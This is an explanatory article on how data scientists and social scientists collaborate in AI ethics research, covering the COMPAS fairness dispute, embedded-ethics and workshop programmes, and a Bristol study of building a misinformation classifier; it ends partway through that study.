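# How data scientists and social scientists do AI ethics research together

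## What the two fields bring and why they have worked apart

AI ethics research studies how AI systems affect people, whether those effects are acceptable, and what the people who build and use the systems should do differently. Data scientists, who here include machine-learning researchers, bring experience in building and testing computational models. Social scientists, such as sociologists, anthropologists and social work scholars, bring experience in studying people and institutions. The two groups have mostly worked apart. Some projects now put them on one team, where they follow a system's development, debate what its outputs mean, check their interpretations against evidence and change the system together. Vocabulary is one difficulty in this work, and the word "fair" has caused the most trouble.

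### What "fair" means to each side

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida, to score how likely an arrested person was to be arrested again. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had classed black people as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. ProPublica called this unfair. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because a given score carried the same chance of re-arrest whatever the person's race. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) concluded in *This Thing Called Fairness* that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the tool performed.

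Both demands are formulas, and the formulas conflict. In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 arrested people, and police later re-arrest 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. The tool had labelled 500 people in A and 250 in B "high risk". In both groups, 60% of the people with that label were re-arrested (300 in A, 150 in B), so the tool is fair by Northpointe's standard. The label also covered 75% of the re-arrested people in each group. But it was wrongly applied to 200 of the 600 people in A who were not re-arrested, or one in three, and to 100 of the 800 in B, or one in eight. As long as the re-arrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, an engineer can equalise these false alarm rates only by letting "high risk" mean a different chance of re-arrest in each group, or by identifying a different share of the re-arrested people in each.

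Lawyers mean something else by fairness. US discrimination law covers both treating someone differently because of race and using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others without a legitimate need. Under due process, defendants should also be able to see the evidence, challenge it and have a voice in the decision, none of which an error rate measures.

A sociologist would probably start further back, with how the arrest records were produced, and then study how courts use the scores. Mulligan and colleagues draw on the ethnography of Angèle Christin, a kind of research that involves spending long periods with a group, watching its work and talking with its members. Christin found probation officers who altered the variables they entered until the tool gave the score they thought right for the defendant. Anyone who audited only the scores would have missed this.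 The two sides also differ over what they are judging, because they define "algorithm" differently. To a computer scientist, it is a well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, while many scholars outside computing use the word for the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software around that procedure.

The gap between the fields has persisted since the COMPAS dispute. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 human-science papers, 23 treated fairness as a product of history, politics and unequal power. Seven of the 25 argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot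 be made fair at all, which a fairness metric cannot show.

These counts probably overstate the distance between the two fields somewhat. The selection criteria for the human-science papers explicitly included critiques of what engineers propose, so the sample leans towards disagreement. And 19 of the engineering reviews also defined fairness by how a decision is made, which is close to the lawyer's concern.

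### What each side contributes

Computer scientists and statisticians contributed the proof that the COMPAS formulas conflict. A court cannot have both properties at once, and everyone who argues about risk scores now has to take that into account. Data scientists also make ethical choices in ordinary work, usually without calling them ethical. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, an essay based on interviews with data scientists, describes one who could not decide whether to give his model people's gender. Including it would let him test the model for gender bias, but leaving it out would let him claim that gender played no part.

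In *Critique and Contribute*, Neff, Tanweer and colleagues (2017) took four criticisms that scholars commonly make of data science and looked for them in the daily work of data scientists. Two of them spent more than two years inside a large university data science programme. The other two belonged to a team that spent over 313 hours watching engineers model the energy use of buildings.

One criticism is that data depend on interpretation from the start. A team in the study wanted to know whether public transport served different communities equally, and had a transit agency's prepaid fare card records. The agency had designed the card system to take payments, and it did not record passengers who paid cash. The team realised that poorer passengers might be more likely to pay cash. "Ridership" in this dataset meant only card-holders, and an analysis that treated them as all passengers could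 have moved services away from the people it was meant to help.

Data also depend on context that may not be in the file. An oceanographer called Rachel combined measurements from dozens of expeditions and found an abrupt jump in her results. It came from one cruise, but nothing in the dataset explained it. She tracked down a researcher who had been aboard and learned that the instrument had run at a different sensitivity, which nobody had recorded. Rachel adjusted the measurements, then worked with the instrument staff so that future cruises would log such changes automatically. Better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the problem, because nobody knew the detail mattered until she tried to use the data in a new way.

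The criticism that people and tools shape the data they produce came up among engineers modelling a new hospital with industry-standard software. The hospital's owners had set an ambitious energy target, and the design team could not tell whether the owners cared deeply about efficiency or had picked a number without knowing what it would cost to reach. The team looked for hints, chose an interpretation and built it into the model's assumptions.

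Finally, people negotiate values through data. A group building a route planner for wheelchair users found that OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, recorded sidewalks only as attributes of streets, so programs could not plot routes along them. The group set out to change the map's standard, and every choice about what to record affected whose needs the map would serve. They interviewed people who use wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and found that some worried about curb cuts while others hardly did. They also realized they had not considered people with impaired vision.

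In all four cases the practitioners noticed the problem themselves, which suggests that data scientists are not simply careless about ethics. Neff and colleagues argue that social scientists still have a role, because an organisation can make unethical decisions even when the people in it are ethical, so it needs a culture, practices and structures that support deliberation about ethics. They add that a social scientist can help a team work out what an ambiguous goal, like the hospital owners' energy target, might mean. That seems right, though their evidence comes from teams that had a good deal of autonomy and mostly faced little commercial pressure, and the data science programme employed the two researchers who studied it.

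Qualitative social scientists also bring methods such as interpretivism, which means asking what an action means to the people involved before counting it. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia's automated editing programs undid one another's work, treated each reversal as conflict, and found a great deal of it. The same year, Geiger and Halfaker followed individual reversals through the logs and asked what the programmers had intended. Often one program had tagged an article as lacking links and another had removed the tag once somebody added a link. They judged that only about 1% of the reversals were conflict.

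Abductive reasoning starts from an observation that current assumptions do not explain and works back to the best available explanation, revising the assumptions along the way. Rachel did this, and data scientists do it constantly, but qualitative researchers are more used to writing down the steps. The difference matters in annotation, which means assigning labels to data. The labelled examples that a team treats as correct when it trains and tests a model are called its ground truth, though they are less certain than the name suggests. Sap and colleagues (2019) showed that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to mark tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. If an annotator working abductively found a friendly use of a word that the guidelines list as a slur, she would treat it as evidence against the guidelines. She would revise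 them, record why, and review the labels she had already assigned.

Reflexivity means examining how one's own assumptions, position and interests affect the research. A data scientist who enters a contest to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can patrol more efficiently, has already assumed that more efficient patrols are good. Someone from a neighbourhood that has a bad history with the police might disagree. A reflexive researcher would write down that assumption and then decide whether to go on.

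### Earlier attempts to bring them together

Social scientists criticized AI systems before they collaborated with the people who built them. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how scientific knowledge and technologies are made and how they shape society. In the 1990s, STS scholars argued that expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules, kept failing because their developers understood too little about the workplaces they were writing for. The critics had a point, but they were not involved in building the systems.

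In biology, the US Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget from 1990 for research on ethical, legal and social implications, and synthetic biology centres later hired their own social scientists. This gave social research a secure place, but usually alongside the laboratory work and with little influence over it.

Responsible innovation was an attempt to move such questions into the research itself. The phrase became more common in European Commission funding programmes from about 2010, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Defining Responsible Research and Innovation*. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) built its own framework around four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Under the framework, researchers describe the impacts that might arise, intended or not, without claiming to predict them. They question the purposes, assumptions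 and areas of ignorance behind the work, open those questions to wider debate, and let the answers change the direction of the research.

EPSRC expects all its researchers to take part, but it says it does not want to be prescriptive and uses the word "required" only for some areas of research. The training is mandatory for PhD students in its doctoral training centres, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* page. It is much less clear whether the training changes what anyone builds. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project on this question, began by observing that hardly anyone had checked.

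Machine-learning researchers meanwhile started their own meetings. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency has run at a major machine-learning conference since 2014, and a separate conference followed that aimed to draw in people from outside the field. Researchers then published several appeals for social scientists to join AI work, but they differed on which kind of social scientist was needed. In *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*, Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) called for experimenters. They argued that researchers were building AI systems faster than anyone was studying how the systems behaved, and blamed incentives that reward novelty. They proposed an online marketplace where engineers would upload algorithms and outside examiners would post tests. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) also called for experimenters, to run studies on people.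 In *AI's social sciences deficit*, Sloane and Moss (2019) objected to this narrow focus and asked engineers to draw on the full range of social science, including qualitative methods.

Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, find many papers that urge AI researchers to use ideas from the arts, humanities and social sciences, but little sign that AI researchers do so. They describe a "parachute" pattern in which a project brings in an outside scholar to advise on one aspect and gives them no part in the rest. Computing researchers complain in turn that humanities projects want them to build tools but offer them no research question of their own. Cushing and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, but they also cite reviews of interdisciplinary research that support it. *BenCSSmark* (2026) similarly finds that few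 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, come from the social sciences or suit their questions, even though social scientists now study AI and use it widely.

Ill feeling has also helped keep the two fields apart. Many of the data scientists interviewed for *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* felt that critics only talked at them. One said he did not answer back because social scientists, unlike him, had learned to debate.

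### Who sets the question and who can change the tool

Researchers use "collaboration" for arrangements that have very little in common. These arrangements are easier to tell apart by who sets the research question and who can change the tool than by the labels project members choose.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who can change the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The builders | The builders, who may ignore the advice |
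| Service | Whichever side commissions the work | The commissioning side, through its instructions |
| Embedding | Mostly the builders, though a colleague in the room can contest it | The builders, with the social scientist present when they decide |
| Co-production | Both sides | Both sides |

The parachuting scholar described by Cushing and colleagues is a consultant. Either field can serve the other. A sociologist may supply the ethics chapter of an engineering grant, or a programmer may build a search tool for historians. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys (2008) named this hierarchical division of labour the subordination-service mode in *Logics of interdisciplinarity*, an eighteen-month study of three interdisciplinary fields. The marketplace that Epstein and colleagues proposed fits none of the rows neatly. Its examiners would choose their own questions, which most consultants cannot do, but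 they would not help change what they tested.

Embedding puts the social scientist inside the team for months or years. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) recommends formal roles in core teams, held long enough for the social scientist to learn the technology and get to know the people. An embedded researcher hears about decisions before they are final, but can influence them only by persuasion.

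In co-production, both sides help shape the question, the analysis and the result. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) also includes citizens and spreads joint decisions over five phases, from framing the problem to maintaining the finished system. Following Sheila Jasanoff, STS scholars also use the word much more broadly, to mean that knowledge and the social order that governs it always shape each other. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023) applies this broader sense to AI practitioners. In this sense every AI system is co-produced, even one that an engineer writes alone, so we can't use it to distinguish joint projects from others.

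### A round of joint work

Joint work tends to cycle through observation, interpretation, validation and calibration. For example, a city housing office might want a model that ranks tenants' complaint letters by urgency. The data scientist trains it on five years of letters and, for ground truth, labels a letter urgent if the office sent an inspector within two days.

A social scientist spends three weeks at the intake desk and sees clerks fast-track letters that cite the housing code. The data scientist looks inside the model and finds that it weights references to the code heavily. When they compare notes, they interpret these observations differently. The social scientist thinks the label partly measures whether a tenant knows the code. The data scientist suggests that people may look up the code when their homes really are dangerous.

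Validation means checking an interpretation, or a model's output, against independent evidence. The team sends inspectors to 200 homes picked at random from all the complaints, and they find dangerous faults in 40. Tenants had cited the code in 20 of those 40 cases, and the model had flagged 18 of their letters, compared with 7 of the 20 letters that didn't cite it. If citing the code were only a sign of danger, the model should have flagged letters about equally serious faults at about the same rate. Worse faults in the homes of tenants who cited the code could still explain the difference, so the team compares the inspectors' severity ratings and finds that the two groups don't differ.

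Calibration means adjusting categories, thresholds, estimates or the team's claims after finding a mismatch. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for scores that match observed frequencies, as Northpointe claimed COMPAS scores did.) Here the team replaces the old label with what inspectors found, retrains the model, and stops describing it as a measure of urgency, because it now estimates the chance that an inspector will find a dangerous fault. Then the social scientist goes back to the intake desk, because clerks who can see a ranking may start to treat letters differently.

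A consultant could have made the same discovery at the desk and put it in a memo, and the office would then have decided whether to retrain the model.

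## Ways of setting up the joint work

In the housing example, the social scientist needed three weeks at the intake desk and a colleague willing to look inside the model. Real projects have to arrange both in advance, and a shared grant is not enough. *Interdisciplinarity does not happen by itself*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU.Ethics, points out that funders and universities call for several disciplines in one project, but hardly anyone names or teaches the skills they need to work together. The arrangements people have tried differ in how long the social scientist stays and how much they depend on the team they are studying.

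### Questioning decisions as researchers make them

Policy scholars call funding decisions "upstream" and regulation "downstream". Midstream modulation is an attempt to influence the decisions researchers make in between, while doing the work. Erik Fisher developed it during a three-year laboratory study, and the US National Science Foundation then funded twenty further studies under the name socio-technical integration research, or STIR. In a typical study, a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for 12 weeks, attends its meetings and repeatedly asks the researchers about their work.

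The visitor's main tool is a protocol that divides a decision into four parts: the opportunity (whatever has made a choice necessary), the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the outcome. The visitor and the researcher go through it together and return to it as the work progresses. They start with ordinary technical choices. For example, a researcher who is asked why they didn't repeat a test may first mention time and money, and then what their supervisor expects.

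Schuurbiers (2011) describes two of these stays in *What happens in the Lab*, one at Delft University of Technology in 2008 and one at Arizona State University in 2009. He followed four PhD students in molecular biology, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. Four more students served as controls and only gave interviews at the start and end. Besides using the protocol, he repeatedly redrew a chart of each student's project for the student to correct.

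Some of the results helped the students with their own research. One was testing compounds one by one to find a chemical that cells use to communicate. Schuurbiers suggested starting from a sample in which the cells were already communicating, and the student agreed that this might be a better approach, since the current one wasn't working. Another student found a mistake in a calculation. He credited the discovery partly to having to explain his work to an outsider and partly to a presentation he was preparing.

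The clearest change in behaviour concerned safety. At his last meeting with one group, Schuurbiers mentioned that people who wore two gloves to keep a toxic chemical off their skin then opened a cupboard with both gloves still on. A heated argument followed about safety rules and lab coats, which nobody seemed to wear. Within days, several people were wearing coats. One had already considered it but expected others to find it odd, and started after seeing a colleague in a coat.

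The protocol also brought out moral considerations that the students had kept to themselves. One Delft student had to put a foreign gene into a micro-organism and could have used either a human or a mouse gene. He had discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, such as which materials were available and which choice was more novel. A protocol meeting revealed that he had ruled out the human gene partly because he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. He would have been less uneasy about DNA synthesised from the human sequence, a new alternative that led to a discussion of whether a gene is anything more than its sequence.

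Other conversations moved beyond lab work to the social value of research. The students believed that research benefits society but were much less sure that their own did. They argued that funders should leave researchers free because nobody can predict the benefits. Schuurbiers asked one student how a funder should then choose between projects. The student proposed going by what most people want, but wavered when Schuurbiers asked whether he would quit his job if most people rejected genetic modification.

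Schuurbiers values these conversations for the reflection itself and doesn't claim that they changed what anyone did in the laboratory. He also warns against generalising from so few people. The controls don't help much, because he doesn't report how their final interviews compared with those of the students he followed. He found that the students' willingness to discuss the big questions depended on whether the visits also helped with their own research. A visitor therefore has to help with the research before criticising it. Even then, Schuurbiers could criticise only up to a point, because as a guest he could not let a disagreement spoil relations with his hosts and had no authority to settle one.

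The protocol would fit decisions in an AI laboratory. For example, a team might find that its annotators disagree about a third of the posts they have labelled. After weighing the deadline against the cost of more labelling, the team could take the majority vote, drop the disputed posts or record the disagreement. If it chose the majority vote, a visitor might ask whose judgements that discards. But a programmer can make this choice in one line of code while the visitor is away, whereas in molecular biology the visitor usually has more time to catch up with an experiment.

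Smolka and Böschen joined a German research cluster that develops brain-inspired hardware for AI, and adapted STIR to reach many organisations at once. They hold recurring workshops and train participants as "brokers" who take the protocol back to their own workplaces (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, 2026).

### Workshops for engineers at Google

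Lange and colleagues chose workshops for engineering teams at Google because a stay of weeks or months may be impractical in a company. Their programme ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Teams volunteered, and a workshop typically lasted a day or two.

Before the workshop, a facilitator talks to whoever asked for it, and the organisers write a scenario, set in the future, about the team's own technology. In the workshop, team members play users, regulators or people who want to misuse the technology. They then discuss whose interests are at stake and what they are unsure about. At the end they write commitments, such as a design change or a further investigation, to add to the planning documents they already use. After workshops that produced commitments, there were signs that teams kept these issues in mind in later project discussions, while workshops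 that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect.

Lange and colleagues list 24 ways a workshop can go wrong. In one session, the lead facilitator got the architecture of the team's system wrong. Several engineers visibly withdrew, until a co-facilitator who knew the field better admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. In another, a senior manager spoke first and used the ethics discussion to justify existing decisions, and the junior engineers went quiet. The facilitators then started collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging what the manager had said.

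A visitor who stays for 12 weeks has time to recover from a blunder about the architecture, but according to Lange and colleagues, some workshop facilitators never recovered from one. Short visits also make the social side of the work harder to see, because the facilitators learn about a project only from one scoping discussion and from what the team chooses to say in front of its manager.

The programme has no formal evaluation. Its organisers didn't systematically check whether teams kept their commitments, and they know nothing about the teams that didn't take part. Every author works or used to work for Google. They acknowledge all of this and call their conclusions practitioners' hypotheses.

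### Embedded ethics in health AI

A group at the Technical University of Munich that includes Stuart McLennan, Alena Buyx and Amelia Fiske has tried a much longer commitment. It began piloting "embedded ethics" in 2019 and later added "and social science" to the name. An ethicist or social scientist joins a health AI project, preferably while the partners are still designing it, and stays until they publish. The embedded researcher attends the regular meetings and, where possible, works in the same place as the developers. In repeated rounds, the researcher studies part of the work, reports back, and agrees with the team on what to change.

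In *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2025) describe nine methods they used across seven projects. A stakeholder analysis usually comes early. The researcher identifies who takes part in the project, whom it will affect and what each of them wants, and looks for likely friction to investigate later. A literature review gives the team a shared understanding of known problems. The group wrote reviews for DR-AI, which worked on diagnostic tools for dermatology and radiology, and for BIOMAP, which searched for biological markers of eczema and psoriasis. Both reviews appeared in dermatology journals, where doctors who might use the technology could read them.

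The researcher can use ethnography once development is under way. In NEUROTECH, which develops treatments for depression, pain and memory problems, the embedded researchers studied how neuroscientists dealt with their patients. They found gaps in thinking about what happens when a brain implant trial ends, including how to maintain the device. They concluded that such trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them.

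Peer-to-peer interviews are conversations with colleagues about their careers, their daily work, the pressures on them and what they think the work is for. In the Geriatronics initiative, which develops robots to assist older people, these interviews showed how the engineers pictured healthcare and how that had shaped the robots. Being a colleague helps the interviewer win trust, but people may leave out what they assume a colleague already knows or what they don't want a colleague to hear.

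The researchers also bring in people from outside the project. In focus groups for Geriatronics, they showed scenarios involving the robots to nursing students, who had no experience with robotics but proposed ways of setting up the machines that the developers hadn't thought of. For BIOMAP, the researchers interviewed patient representatives, data analysts and people from drug companies, among others. They found that ethical problems in that field were hard to separate from scientific ones and from the difficulty of getting results into clinics.

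Bias analysis is the most technical of the methods. The researcher checks whether a dataset represents the people the model is for, and then looks for missing variables. METHAD is an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals. Its advice would have been poor if it had considered only how much longer a treatment might let a patient live, so the team made sure it also considered the patient's expected quality of life. In MedAIcine, researchers tested models that flag unusual chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than among young ones, which put old women at a particular disadvantage that separate checks by sex and by age would have missed.

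In workshops, the embedded researchers present their findings and the team decides what to do about them. DR-AI's workshops drew on model cards and data sheets, which are standard forms for recording the intended and unsuitable uses of a model or dataset and what may affect its results. The discussion informed the limitations section of a joint paper on classifying skin lesions. In the robotics project, engineers and nurses built a care robot out of Lego, explained their designs to each other and agreed on a framework for responsible research. The last method is joint publication. One robotics paper combined legal analysis and stakeholders' views with engineering to set requirements for a data recorder inside a healthcare robot.

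The embedded researchers had quite different amounts of influence in the seven projects. METHAD's team of two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist chose the moral framework and built the model together, which is closer to co-production than to embedding (although none of them was a social scientist). In INTERVENE, an international genetics consortium, the ethics researchers had a separate work package and advised the others.

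Willem and colleagues report on their own method and give examples in which it worked. They describe no case of developers rejecting a recommendation, which would have shown more about how much influence an embedded researcher has. They report that technical colleagues often want the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge their research, which leaves less time for studying the technology. Partners with trade secrets to protect may not talk openly. The group recommends at least one full-time post for the whole project, but many projects can't afford that, especially in poorer countries. It advises those projects to embed someone for selected phases and to study fewer topics.

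### A critic from outside the team

Nothing in the Munich toolbox deals directly with the risk that an embedded researcher will start to see things as the team does. Wellcome Data Labs, the data science team of the British research funder Wellcome, designed a scheme with that risk in mind. Its product teams were "agile", meaning that they built software in short cycles and revised it as they went. Mikhailov (2019), in *A new method for ethical data science*, wanted to reduce problems such as inadvertent bias, and to do so measurably, without making these teams less effective. His scheme has three steps:

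1. A user researcher, someone who studies how people use software, joins the team. This person has experience of both agile work and social research, and has the explicit task of testing the team's models for their possible social impact.
2. The researcher works at the team's pace, revises the analysis in each cycle, and passes on early conclusions so that the data scientists can change course.
3. The researcher pairs up with a social scientist outside the team, who criticises the analysis.

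Mikhailov added the critic because people want to fit in. They may find it hard to criticise close colleagues, or slip into groupthink without noticing. He also expected social researchers to have trouble keeping up with software developers, but thought they could because user experience specialists had already done so.

The pairing is a safeguard that takes few resources and could be added to any of the other arrangements. But the critic reviews the embedded researcher's analysis, and so may never hear of a problem the researcher missed or quietly left out. The critic may also work for Wellcome, despite being outside the team. Mikhailov gives neither social scientist the power to delay a release, so the developers can ignore them both. He called the approach an experiment, said he was not at all certain that it would work, and had no results to report.

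### Exploring the data together

Heather Ford's *Big Data and Small* describes a collaboration in which nobody joined anyone else's team. Ford was an ethnographer at Ushahidi, a non-profit technology company, when she met the computer scientists Dave Musicant and Shilad Sen at a conference in 2011. Musicant and Sen had a dataset of 67 million source postings from about 3.5 million Wikipedia articles and didn't know what to do with it. Ford had studied how editors handle sources during breaking news, but couldn't tell whether her cases were typical. For two years the three talked on Skype every few months, compared findings and planned the next analysis. They published a joint paper in 2013.

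An expert on Wikipedia told Ford that editors often find information in local sources but cite Western ones. This gave the group a reason to analyse where the cited sources came from. It also changed how they understood citations. Editors may cite whatever other people are likely to respect, so the dataset couldn't show what editors had read. The 67 million postings alone would have given the group little reason to suspect this.

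The group also shared the work of classifying a random sample by hand, although the obvious plan was to leave it to the ethnographer. Ford led the work on the categories, Musicant and Sen challenged her definitions, and all three classified sources and checked one another's results. Ford thinks many collaborations fail because they divide tasks by discipline, so that the data scientists become technicians and the ethnographers fill in some context during the write-up. In her project, she learned what choices go into a large-scale analysis, and Sen later used the coding scheme as an example in a methods class. In collaborative ethnography, which researchers at Bristol have practised with data scientists, the people under study similarly help interpret the findings.

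Ford attributes some of the collaboration's success to personalities that happened to combine well. The arrangement stayed informal and would be hard to write into a grant application. The three collaborators were also studying Wikipedia, so none of them had to tell a colleague that a product was harmful.

Two consultancies, ReD Associates and Cognizant, sell a more structured process in which ethnographers and data analysts frame a client's problem together, collect and interpret data side by side, and then deploy a new or improved algorithm. Arora, Krenchel and colleagues (2018) report in *Contextual Analytics* that this gives better results, but they work for the firms that sell it.

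### Closeness and independence

The usual view is that a social scientist who works closely with a team gains access and influence but loses independence. There is good evidence for the gain in access. The Delft student had not told his supervisors about his unease over human DNA, and it would probably never have appeared in a paper. Schuurbiers heard about it because he was there week after week, asking about small decisions.

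There is also some evidence that embedded researchers influenced their hosts, but mostly where the hosts had to give up little. Wearing a lab coat is almost no sacrifice for a scientist, and including a frank limitations section is not a much larger one for a research team. None of these accounts describes an embedded researcher who persuaded a team to give up something it badly wanted, such as a launch date.

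The loss of independence is harder to document because withheld criticism leaves no record. Schuurbiers, Mikhailov, and Lange and colleagues all describe the danger, but none gives an example of a researcher softening or dropping a finding. Lange and colleagues come closest to explaining how it might happen. Facilitators who know the technology well win the engineers' respect, and one spoke of "earning the right to push back", but such facilitators may also accept the engineers' view of the problem without question. Engineers also listen more readily when ethics seems to serve their own goals, and a facilitator who relies on this may lend respectability to what the team already planned to do.

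Closeness to a team is also different from dependence on it, though the usual view conflates them. Ford worked closely with Musicant and Sen for two years, but she had her own job and research and could have left. Google's facilitators spent only a day or two with each team, yet they worked for the same company. Schuurbiers had outside funding but still needed his hosts' goodwill to get into the laboratory. Dependence seems more likely than closeness to threaten a researcher's independence, although nobody in these projects compared a dependent researcher with an independent one on the same system.

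If that is right, moving the social scientist further away is the wrong remedy, because they would lose access and still be dependent. A project could instead keep them working alongside the data scientists, pay them from a separate grant, and agree at the start that they may publish unwelcome findings. Mikhailov's outside critic would be a useful addition, preferably with access to both the models and the analysis.

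| Arrangement | Who joins whom, and for how long | What happens in each round | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR | A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks | They go through current decisions with the researchers, using the protocol | Small changes in practice, and reflection on wider questions | The visitor needs the hosts' goodwill and has no authority |
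| Google's workshops | Facilitators meet a volunteer team for a day or two | The team acts out a scenario, discusses it and writes commitments | Commitments in planning documents | Engineers dismiss the facilitators, or the commitments lapse |
| Embedded ethics and social science | An ethicist or social scientist joins a health AI project, ideally full-time from start to finish | They study part of the work, report back and agree changes | Bias findings, recommendations and joint papers | It costs a lot, and colleagues expect an ethics board |
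| Wellcome Data Labs | A user researcher joins a software team, with no set end date | They test models and report back, and an outside critic reviews the analysis | No reported results | The critic may not hear about what the researcher missed |
| Ford's Wikipedia study | Nobody joins anybody; three researchers talked every few months for two years | They compared findings and planned the next analysis | A joint paper and new skills | It relies on personal chemistry and is hard to plan |
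| Contextual Analytics | Ethnographers and data analysts work together for a client, for one project | They frame the problem, collect and interpret data, and deploy the result | A new or improved algorithm | The two sides drift back to working separately, or can't get the data |

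## Observing a model as it is built

A study at the University of Bristol covers one AI system from the definition of the problem to its possible use, whereas accounts of embedded researchers usually cover only a few decisions that the researcher happened to discuss with a team. Two data scientists, Dan Saattrup Nielsen and Ryan McConville, were building a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to detect misinformation on social media. Two STS scholars, Andrés Domínguez Hernández and Richard Owen, met them regularly for about eight months while they built it. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) reports what the four of them found, and *'We have opened a can of worms'* (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024) describes how they worked.

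### How the four worked together

Domínguez Hernández and Owen ran the responsible innovation work at REPHRAIN, an EPSRC-funded UK research centre on online harms. They met the leaders of several of the centre's technology projects to find one to work with. Nielsen and McConville, both data scientists, shared their interest in how to define misinformation and reduce its harm. Nielsen and McConville's project, CLARITI, already had its funding, deadlines and planned publications. The collaboration was not part of those plans, and the two data scientists accepted the invitation voluntarily.

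Neither group knew the other's methods, and at first nobody could say what the work would involve. The two groups agreed early on that the social scientists would lead, because they had proposed the study. The social scientists designed it, organised the data collection and chaired the discussions. The data scientists explained their methods and the state of their field, commented on the interpretation and helped to write the recommendations.

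The study was a collaborative ethnography, so the data scientists helped interpret the findings and write them up. They explained what they were doing, and the social scientists asked about the assumptions behind it, beginning with what the data scientists counted as misinformation and what they counted as true. The group drew mind maps of points where the work could have gone differently, and a diagram of the five steps in building the model: defining the problem, choosing inputs and outputs, assembling the ground truth, validating the model and deploying it. Drawing the diagram taught the social scientists how the technology worked, and the five steps became the outline of the joint paper.

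The social scientists wrote the first interpretations, and the data scientists corrected mistakes and added technical detail. Some interim drafts justified the model as machine-learning papers usually do, with claims such as better accuracy or a bigger dataset. In later rounds the four reworked the text and looked for words that readers from either field would understand.

Both papers describe meetings rather than days spent at the data scientists' desks. The meetings took much less time than a conventional ethnography would have, but the social scientists probably heard mostly about choices the data scientists thought worth mentioning.

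The team looked for what they called algorithmic contingencies, which are points in building a model where a different choice or assumption could have led to a different outcome. A contingency need not be a mistake, and the team didn't set out to remove bias from the model. For example, relying on scientists to correct false claims is a bias, but the team thought it was acceptable even though scientists are sometimes wrong.

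### Defining the problem

CLARITI began as a study of medical misinformation and the influencers who promote it, according to REPHRAIN's project page, *CLARITI*. Its scope had widened by the time Nielsen and McConville (2022) presented the project's dataset in *MuMiN*. They argued that nobody should train a detection system on a single topic, because misinformation turns up in every area of life. One model would now have to classify claims about vaccines, elections and wars by the same signs.

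Researchers have to decide in advance what those signs are. Some look at writing style, on the theory that people who invent news try to make it lively. Others look at how posts spread. The CLARITI team expected misinformation to spread faster than factual claims, and expected people to reply to it and retweet it differently. They also expected the posts discussing it to carry different images and hashtags, and to come from users with different followers and posting habits. Finally, they hypothesized that a classifier trained on one language or topic would not work on others.

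The team decided what data to collect based on these hypotheses, which came from earlier studies, experiments and plausible assumptions. Any of them could be wrong about a particular post. For example, news of a real earthquake also spreads fast. Once a hypothesis has become a column of numbers in a dataset, an outsider can question it only if the developers have written down why they included that column.

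### Choosing inputs and outputs

A model's training data depends heavily on what its developers can get. When CLARITI was collecting data, Twitter let academics download 10 million tweets a month, while Meta made access harder. Developers who can't get the data they want often use a substitute. Some have used satirical articles in place of fake news, for example, but a model trained on them may learn to detect humour instead.

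CLARITI's verdicts came from a Google service that collects the work of fact-checking organisations, and its social media posts came from Twitter. Both sources were easy to access, and other researchers also used them, which made results easier to compare.

The technical paper describes the many smaller choices that followed. Nielsen and McConville first searched Google's service for "coronavirus" and "covid" in dozens of languages to find active organisations. They found 115 and collected every claim these organisations had checked, about 128,000 in all. Then they searched Twitter for posts about each claim, discarded posts with fewer than five retweets, and used a language model to match the remaining posts to the claims by similarity of meaning. They named the finished dataset MuMiN. Its largest version has 12,914 claims in 41 languages and over 21 million tweets. About half of the claims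 concern Covid-19.

The five-retweet threshold removed 90% of the posts the search found. The data scientists wanted a tool that could catch stories before they went viral, and they treated retweets as a sign of some interest in a story. But they also expected misinformation to spread faster than factual claims, and the threshold leaves out posts of both kinds that hardly spread, so a model trained on the rest can't learn much about them. The joint paper doesn't discuss the threshold, so eight months of meetings evidently didn't bring out every important choice.

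The team chose two output categories, "factual" and "misinformation". They needed a third, "other", for verdicts that fitted neither, but left those claims out of the dataset.

### Deciding what counts as true

The social scientists' main objection was that the project accepted the fact-checkers' verdicts without question. Fact-checkers make mistakes and have political leanings and commercial interests like anyone else, and they choose which claims to check. The data scientists replied that they already had a problem with these verdicts, because fact-checkers sometimes disagree about a claim. The social scientists then asked them to explain how the disagreements had affected the classifier's design and scores.

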